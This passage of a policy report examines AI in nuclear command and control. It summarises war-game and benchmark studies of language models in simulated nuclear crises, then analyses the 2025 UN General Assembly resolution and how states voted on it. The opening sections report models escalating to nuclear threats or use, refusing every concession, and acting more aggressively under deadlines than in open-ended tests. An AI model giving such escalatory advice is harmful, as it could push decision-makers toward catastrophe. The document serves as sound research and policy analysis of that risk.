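The widely quoted 95 per cent is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side reached 450 or higher. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* publicised it in those words. The figure is not the share of decisions in which models chose nuclear weapons, or the share of games that ended in all-out nuclear war. By coincidence, both sides also made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 per cent of games.

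Even "use" may be slightly too strong, because two of the rungs above 450 are threats that a model could reach without having fired anything. These are a strategic nuclear threat at 850 and a final warning at 950. The game also had an accident rule, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up one to three rungs. A model that chose only to threaten a strike, at 350, could therefore end up carrying one out.

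The next table shows how often each model reached the higher levels. Each model led a country 14 times, including both sides when it played itself.

| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | Twice, both through the accident rule |

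No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all actions. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline but in only one of its six open-ended games. The deadline games also had different stories, so time pressure was not the only difference. This may still be Payne's most useful result for buyers of such software, because anyone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious.

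The design of these games pushed the players towards escalation, so a model that used nuclear weapons was partly following its instructions. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the instructions mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered" to prevent national destruction.

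### A larger test of the same question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these pressures. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, worked with Scale AI, which has developed AI systems for the US government. They wrote 151 short scenarios on nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

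In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. GLM, a Chinese model, had the highest total at 23 per cent, of which 22 percentage points were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

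The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Some of that variation came from the test, which shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes answers more random. A defence ministry could choose a setting that gives the same answer every time, but that answer could still be wrong.

Details that should perhaps have been irrelevant also affected the models' recommendations. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea. Three recommended them more often when the scenario mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

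### What the games cannot show

None of these experiments involved a real command system. The models were general commercial products without special training, classified intelligence or a military staff to question their advice. No human teams played Payne's game under the same rules, so nobody knows whether people would have done better than 95 per cent. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

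Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that a war game is a method for studying human judgment, so a game without people can show only how the models behave. They also offer a plausible explanation for why the models escalate. Language models learn from published writing, and strategists have published much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom reach the training data.

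Even if that explanation is correct, the models are no safer as advisers. If a model has learned the public language of deterrence but not the doubts officials express in private, it may give a president advice that those officials would normally soften. The results do not reliably predict how a nuclear crisis would end, but they are good evidence that a ministry should test a model with different deadlines, countries and wordings before letting it draft options.

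### Proposals for limits

Dumbacher wants to keep AI out of early warning and out of command and control. She thinks it should not replace the people who report incoming missiles, that the confirmation of a warning should remain only partly automated, and that officials on emergency conference calls should use only verified, unaltered data. She would allow AI in cyber defence, business processes and simple tasks such as looking after backup power.

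Chris McGuire, a former American official, wants AI throughout NC3 except in the decision itself, and disagrees with her mainly about warning. Excluding AI from warning would mean giving up a model that might recognise sunlight on clouds as a false alarm. But nobody can yet test such a model against realistic attacks, which weakens his case. Until somebody can, the possible benefit is as uncertain as the danger, which is much greater.

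Separating systems is a less drastic option. Officers could assess the raw signals before seeing the model's conclusion, and engineers could keep the model's output from reaching the conference call automatically. The model could still draw attention to something people had missed, but its errors wouldn't pass straight up the chain of command. This would lose some of the time officials hope to save. It also conflicts with the Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear command more closely with its other networks.

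SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, has mostly recommended that governments negotiate the limits. In a 2020 study led by Vincent Boulanin, it called for more transparency and for discussions on concrete restrictions on AI in nuclear forces. In a 2024 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh listed practical obstacles that may slow adoption anyway, including unreliable results, vulnerability to cyberattack and a lack of good data. The 2018 RAND study focused less on forbidding particular functions. It discussed how AI might reduce miscalculation by improving intelligence, as well as the danger to forces that depend on hiding.

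In *War on the Rocks* in 2024, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed that states set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, much as regulators set limits for serious accidents at nuclear power plants. This reliability standard has an advantage over a promise to keep a human in the loop because it covers the whole chain, including a person who trusts a false warning.

The base-rate example shows how demanding such a standard would be. If a model produced one false attack warning a year and the people above it rejected 99.9 per cent of them, the annual chance of a mistaken launch order would still be one in 1,000, the same as in the earlier example of an automated launch system. A government could calculate the risk from the software far more precisely than the risk from the people who check its warnings, because no laboratory can measure how often a frightened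 president and staff would reject a convincing false warning.

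## The United Nations vote on AI in nuclear command

In 2025 Mexico drafted a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution covers all of NC3, including the software that would supply a president with warnings and options. A promise that a human will decide on nuclear use does not cover most of that software. Klare describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in NC3. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although five had affirmed in some form that people should decide on nuclear use.

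### How Mexico built the text

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 and submitted its draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN General Assembly record. Bolivia, Brazil and other countries joined them later. All six original sponsors belong to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The resolution does not mention the ban treaty. Leaving it out removed an easy reason to vote no, since Britain, France and the United States listed references to the treaty among their objections to other drafts that autumn.

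Mexico's delegate told the First Committee on 30 October that the draft would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate also said the consultations had produced a kind of dialogue the committee generally lacks.

Supporters disagreed about how those consultations had changed the text. Egypt regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back", as the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records. Switzerland praised Mexico for making the draft more focused and balanced, and gave this as one reason for voting in favour. The concessions appear to have won votes, but none from a country with nuclear weapons.

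### What the Assembly asked for

The resolution has four operative paragraphs, the part of a UN text that contains its requests and decisions:

1. The Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight continue over NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines that affirm this control and put it into practice. These policies should also state that NC3 systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.
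3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament forums and treaty meetings.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, which began in September 2026.

"Demands" is among the strongest verbs the Assembly uses, but it creates no legal duty here. Each of the first three paragraphs includes the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" so that nobody can cite the resolution as approving of nuclear weapons as long as they are carefully supervised.

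In the preamble to its resolution, the UN General Assembly cites two pledges on human control over nuclear launches, one affirmed by Biden and Xi in 2024 and a broader one made by Britain and France. The resolution's operative paragraphs go further than either. For example, a program defending a military network might detect suspicious traffic during a crisis and cut a communications link without human approval. This would be compatible with the Biden–Xi wording because the president would still decide whether to launch. The British and French wording would require human involvement only if the link was critical to informing or carrying out a decision. Under the first operative paragraph of the resolution, the program would need human control and oversight whether or not the link was critical, because it operates inside the command system.

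The Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", or specify whether a person must approve each action or only supervise the system as a whole. A government could therefore argue that an engineer who can switch the system off is already overseeing it.

The first paragraph also covers software without AI. A system that follows fixed rules, as the Soviet Perimeter system did, is part of nuclear command and would also need human control. The request for published doctrines covers only systems that integrate AI.

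The word "initiate" in the second paragraph is ambiguous. Taken literally, it rules out a warning program that automatically summons a president to an emergency conference, because the program would start a decision even though the president would make it. The sponsors more likely meant automated launch, but a government worried about its warning systems had some reason to want clearer language.

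The second paragraph also addresses "nuclear-weapon States", which in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) means only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and North Korea used the term for themselves during the committee's debate, but most governments do not accept that use. The request to publish doctrine therefore arguably covers only five of the nine nuclear arsenals, although the demand for human control covers them all. The other four include North Korea's, and that country's law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system.

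The resolution's preamble also understates what the United States had pledged. It attributes the broader pledge, about informing and executing decisions, only to Britain and France, although the United States had made it too. It cites the United States only for its narrower statement with China.

Switzerland abstained on the preamble's technical paragraph because the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI. The criticism is fair, since intruders can break into a command system that uses no AI, while poisoned training data affects only systems that learn. The paragraph also describes automation bias as affecting training data, although the term refers to people's tendency to trust machines too much. Switzerland added that the wording might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Normally, several officials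 can reject a false warning before it leads to a launch.

### Who voted how

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the plenary vote a month later, the Central African Republic joined them. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

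At least 41 of the 44 abstentions came from countries without nuclear weapons. Japan and Australia both depend on American nuclear protection, but Japan abstained in committee while Australia voted in favour, so an alliance with the United States did not determine how a government voted.

The United Nations count from 1 December allows a comparison with other resolutions the Assembly adopted that day:

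| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |

The nuclear text received 49 fewer votes in favor than the general text on military AI, but only four more against. Most of the governments that withheld support were unwilling to openly oppose human control over nuclear command.

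The ban treaty won almost the same number of votes, but five times as many states opposed it. At least 36 governments that voted against the ban treaty therefore did not vote against the resolution on AI. Japan and Pakistan, for example, opposed the committee's draft on the ban treaty and abstained on Mexico's draft on AI. The division over nuclear disarmament also affected the vote on AI, but less severely.

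Three of the nine countries that opposed the resolution have no nuclear weapons. Burundi voted against all three resolutions on military AI that day. Argentina abstained on the other two, but it joined Israel and the United States in opposing a text on a nuclear-weapon-free Middle East. These votes may reflect general diplomatic alignment more than any view about nuclear command.

### The objection about benefits

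Britain, France and the United States gave only one objection, that the draft neglected AI's potential benefits. As a description of the text, this is largely correct. The preamble has a paragraph on opportunities, but it covers verification, irreversibility, transparency and accountability in nuclear disarmament. It does not mention the uses that American officials have promoted, such as faster assessment of warnings and better cyber defence.

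The objection does not explain the vote, however, because other governments made much the same complaint and voted differently:

| Government | Complaint about benefits | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The text needed more balance and more on AI's opportunities | For |
| Switzerland | It could have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war | For |
| Japan | Risks and opportunities need to be balanced | Abstained |
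| India | AI could improve nuclear command, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology | Abstained |
| Britain, France and the United States | The text did not sufficiently reflect potential benefits | Against |

The preamble omits benefits of AI, which could make the resolution one-sided, but nothing in the resolution would prevent a government from pursuing them. The first paragraph accepts that some command systems will include AI and demands that people control them. A model that helped officers recognise sunlight on clouds as a false alarm, for example, would be acceptable if the officers kept control of it.

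The disarmament language was probably not the main obstacle either. In the same explanation of vote, the three governments said they shared the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

The three states had stronger reasons for concern that their explanation didn't mention: the text goes beyond their pledge and asks for published policies. RSIS suggests that nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. That fits with how easy it would be to comply at first. One carefully worded paragraph in a national doctrine could satisfy much of the request, but other states could then keep asking what it meant. This is an inference about motives, and a simple test would be to add a sentence to the text on AI's benefits for warning and cyber defence. If the three still voted no, the omission of those benefits could hardly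 have been their decisive objection.

Klare connects the American vote with President Trump's call for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and with the technology industry's hostility to international controls. This may partly explain the vote of the United States, which also opposed the general resolution on military AI. It does not explain the British and French votes. Neither country opposed the general resolution or abstained on it, so they evidently objected to rules about nuclear command, not to all UN resolutions on military AI.

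### Russia's objection about timing

Russia explained its vote before the committee acted and urged other countries to vote no as well. It argued that the nuclear uses of AI belonged in a wider discussion of strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons. It called the initiative "clearly premature" because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. Without agreed definitions, it said, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

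Russia's complaint about definitions is accurate, and other governments also made it. Switzerland said the text did not consider what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, and India said some concepts lacked a common understanding. But the third operative paragraph asks governments to develop common understandings, which is a sensible response to the problem. The first paragraph does not depend on a definition of AI, because it covers command systems whether or not they use AI.

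Russia has a stronger case when it says that the Assembly prejudged the discussion. The sponsors demanded human control first and asked governments to define it afterwards. Diplomats often work in this order, but it lets every government claim that its existing practice complies.

The argument for talks among nuclear-armed states also has some merit, because only they know how their systems work, and they will not describe those systems to 193 countries. Australia, which voted in favour, agreed that nuclear-weapon states are "ultimately responsible" for managing these risks and encouraged Mexico to keep engaging them. The resolution does not prevent nuclear-armed states from talking to each other first.

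Smaller talks, however, have produced little that outsiders can see. China, Russia and the United States reportedly discussed AI in nuclear command before their presidents' declaration of November 2026, but the published declaration does not mention it. Countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a mistaken launch, so they have good reason to want a say before the nuclear-armed states finish their talks.

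### Why China, India and Pakistan abstained

India gave the fullest explanation of the three. On 3 November 2025, it told the committee its position was that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This statement came almost a year before Manish Tewari's at the UN and was more direct, because it described India's own position. India added that AI in nuclear command raised questions but was a very complex subject that needed further deliberation.

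India's vote is consistent with this explanation, since India accepted human control over the decision but withheld support from a text that extends control to the whole command system. Its objection to stigmatising technology is less persuasive, because the resolution's title refers to "possible risks", the preamble includes a paragraph on AI's opportunities, and the operative paragraphs contain no instruction to governments to remove AI from anything.

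RSIS reports that Pakistan objected that the resolution missed risks beyond NC3 and overlooked how differently states manage these systems and disclose information about them. The first is a real gap. For example, software that tracks an enemy's submarines might belong to an intelligence agency rather than nuclear command. Egypt also worried about AI throughout the life of nuclear weapons but supported the resolution as a start.

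Pakistan's objection about disclosure is weaker, because the Assembly invited governments to inform others voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so each can decide how much to reveal. If "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning, the request also does not formally apply to Pakistan.

China's reasons are harder to establish. According to RSIS, they were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, but those states gave different reasons. Russia thought the discussion premature, while the three Western governments wanted the draft to include more about AI's benefits. China's comments on a Japanese draft resolution on nuclear disarmament offer a clue. China opposed that resolution, saying that transparency measures should be voluntary and should suit each country's forces and security. It also rejected attempts to turn some countries' practices into uniform standards.

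A request to publish nuclear doctrine on AI could look like such a standard. But the text makes informing other states voluntary, cites China's own statement with Biden in its preamble, and welcomes further statements like it. China may therefore have found it awkward to vote no and easier to abstain.

### How much the resolution is worth

RSIS, the most positive of the independent commentators, calls the resolution a significant step towards global governance because it gives governments a common reference point and a platform for further discussion. It also accepts that hard questions remain, such as how to define control, what counts as oversight and how to hold a government accountable for a secret system.

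The reference point is the more important of these two contributions because it lets an official or a member of parliament ask a government whether it accepts human control over its whole command system, not only over a launch. The platform is small. The Assembly added one item to an agenda, and Mexico had promised delegations that there would be no new process. Switzerland, which supported the text, complained that it did not set out clearly enough how follow-up work should proceed.

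The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, is more reserved. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The vote supports this assessment, since the states that must carry out the request did not vote for it. Their existing pledges range from the broad British, French and American wording to none at all. The Assembly urged other governments to make similar declarations but cannot compel them to.

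Disarmament groups also worry that careful control could make nuclear weapons seem more acceptable. Reaching Critical Will reported the vote as another worrying development, alongside threats to resume nuclear testing and withdrawals from humanitarian disarmament treaties. Among governments, Zimbabwe (2025) put the abolitionist point most clearly, saying it supported the resolution "not as a license" for any use or threat of nuclear weapons. It wanted "total and uncompromised human control" until governments eliminate them, which is more than the text requires. Iran praised the resolution for calling for "meaningful human control", although the word "meaningful" does not appear in it.

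These statements suggest that the 118 supporters differ on what control means. Some want a person to approve every important action, while others would accept reliable supervision. The wording is loose enough for all of them, which helped the resolution pass but will make the common understandings harder to write.

### The disarmament forums in 2026

The Assembly left the details to existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. The most important of these in 2026 was the review conference of the NPT, a treaty that includes all five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Zimbabwe had said these states should account for their conduct at such conferences, and Britain, France and the United States had told the First Committee that they aimed to make this one a success.

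The review conference ended in May 2026 without the consensus needed to adopt a final document. Its parties had also failed to agree on one in 2015 and 2022. An unadopted draft can show which wording negotiators were considering, but it commits nobody, so the nuclear-weapon states left without any new agreed commitment on AI in nuclear command.

The resolution's fourth paragraph scheduled the subject to return to the General Assembly that autumn. An agenda item lets governments propose a new text each year, as the Netherlands and South Korea have done on military AI. The United States had already asked the sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to submit them only every two or three years, especially if the wording seldom changes. It also told the committee that a shortage of conferences, working groups and joint statements was not holding up nuclear disarmament, and blamed China and Russia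 for refusing serious arms control.

Repeating a resolution can still be useful if the text or the votes change. India, for instance, could switch from abstaining to voting for a text with clearer definitions and a paragraph on AI's benefits for nuclear command. A text that won more votes from non-nuclear states but none from the nine nuclear-armed states would put more political pressure on the nine, but none of them would have accepted anything new.

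The parties to the ban treaty also held a conference in 2026, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. It ended on 4 December with a declaration by the treaty's 75 parties. These countries have renounced nuclear weapons, so they have no launch systems of their own to keep under human control, and their declarations do not bind the nuclear-armed states.

The NPT conference includes the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, but any party can prevent agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The ban treaty's parties can agree more easily because they reject nuclear weapons altogether, but the nuclear-armed states, whose software is in question, stay away. The General Assembly includes all nine nuclear-armed states and can decide by majority, which is why Mexico could get a resolution adopted there, but it can only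 make recommendations. Talks held only among the nuclear-armed states, which is close to what Russia prefers, would exclude every government that voted for the resolution.
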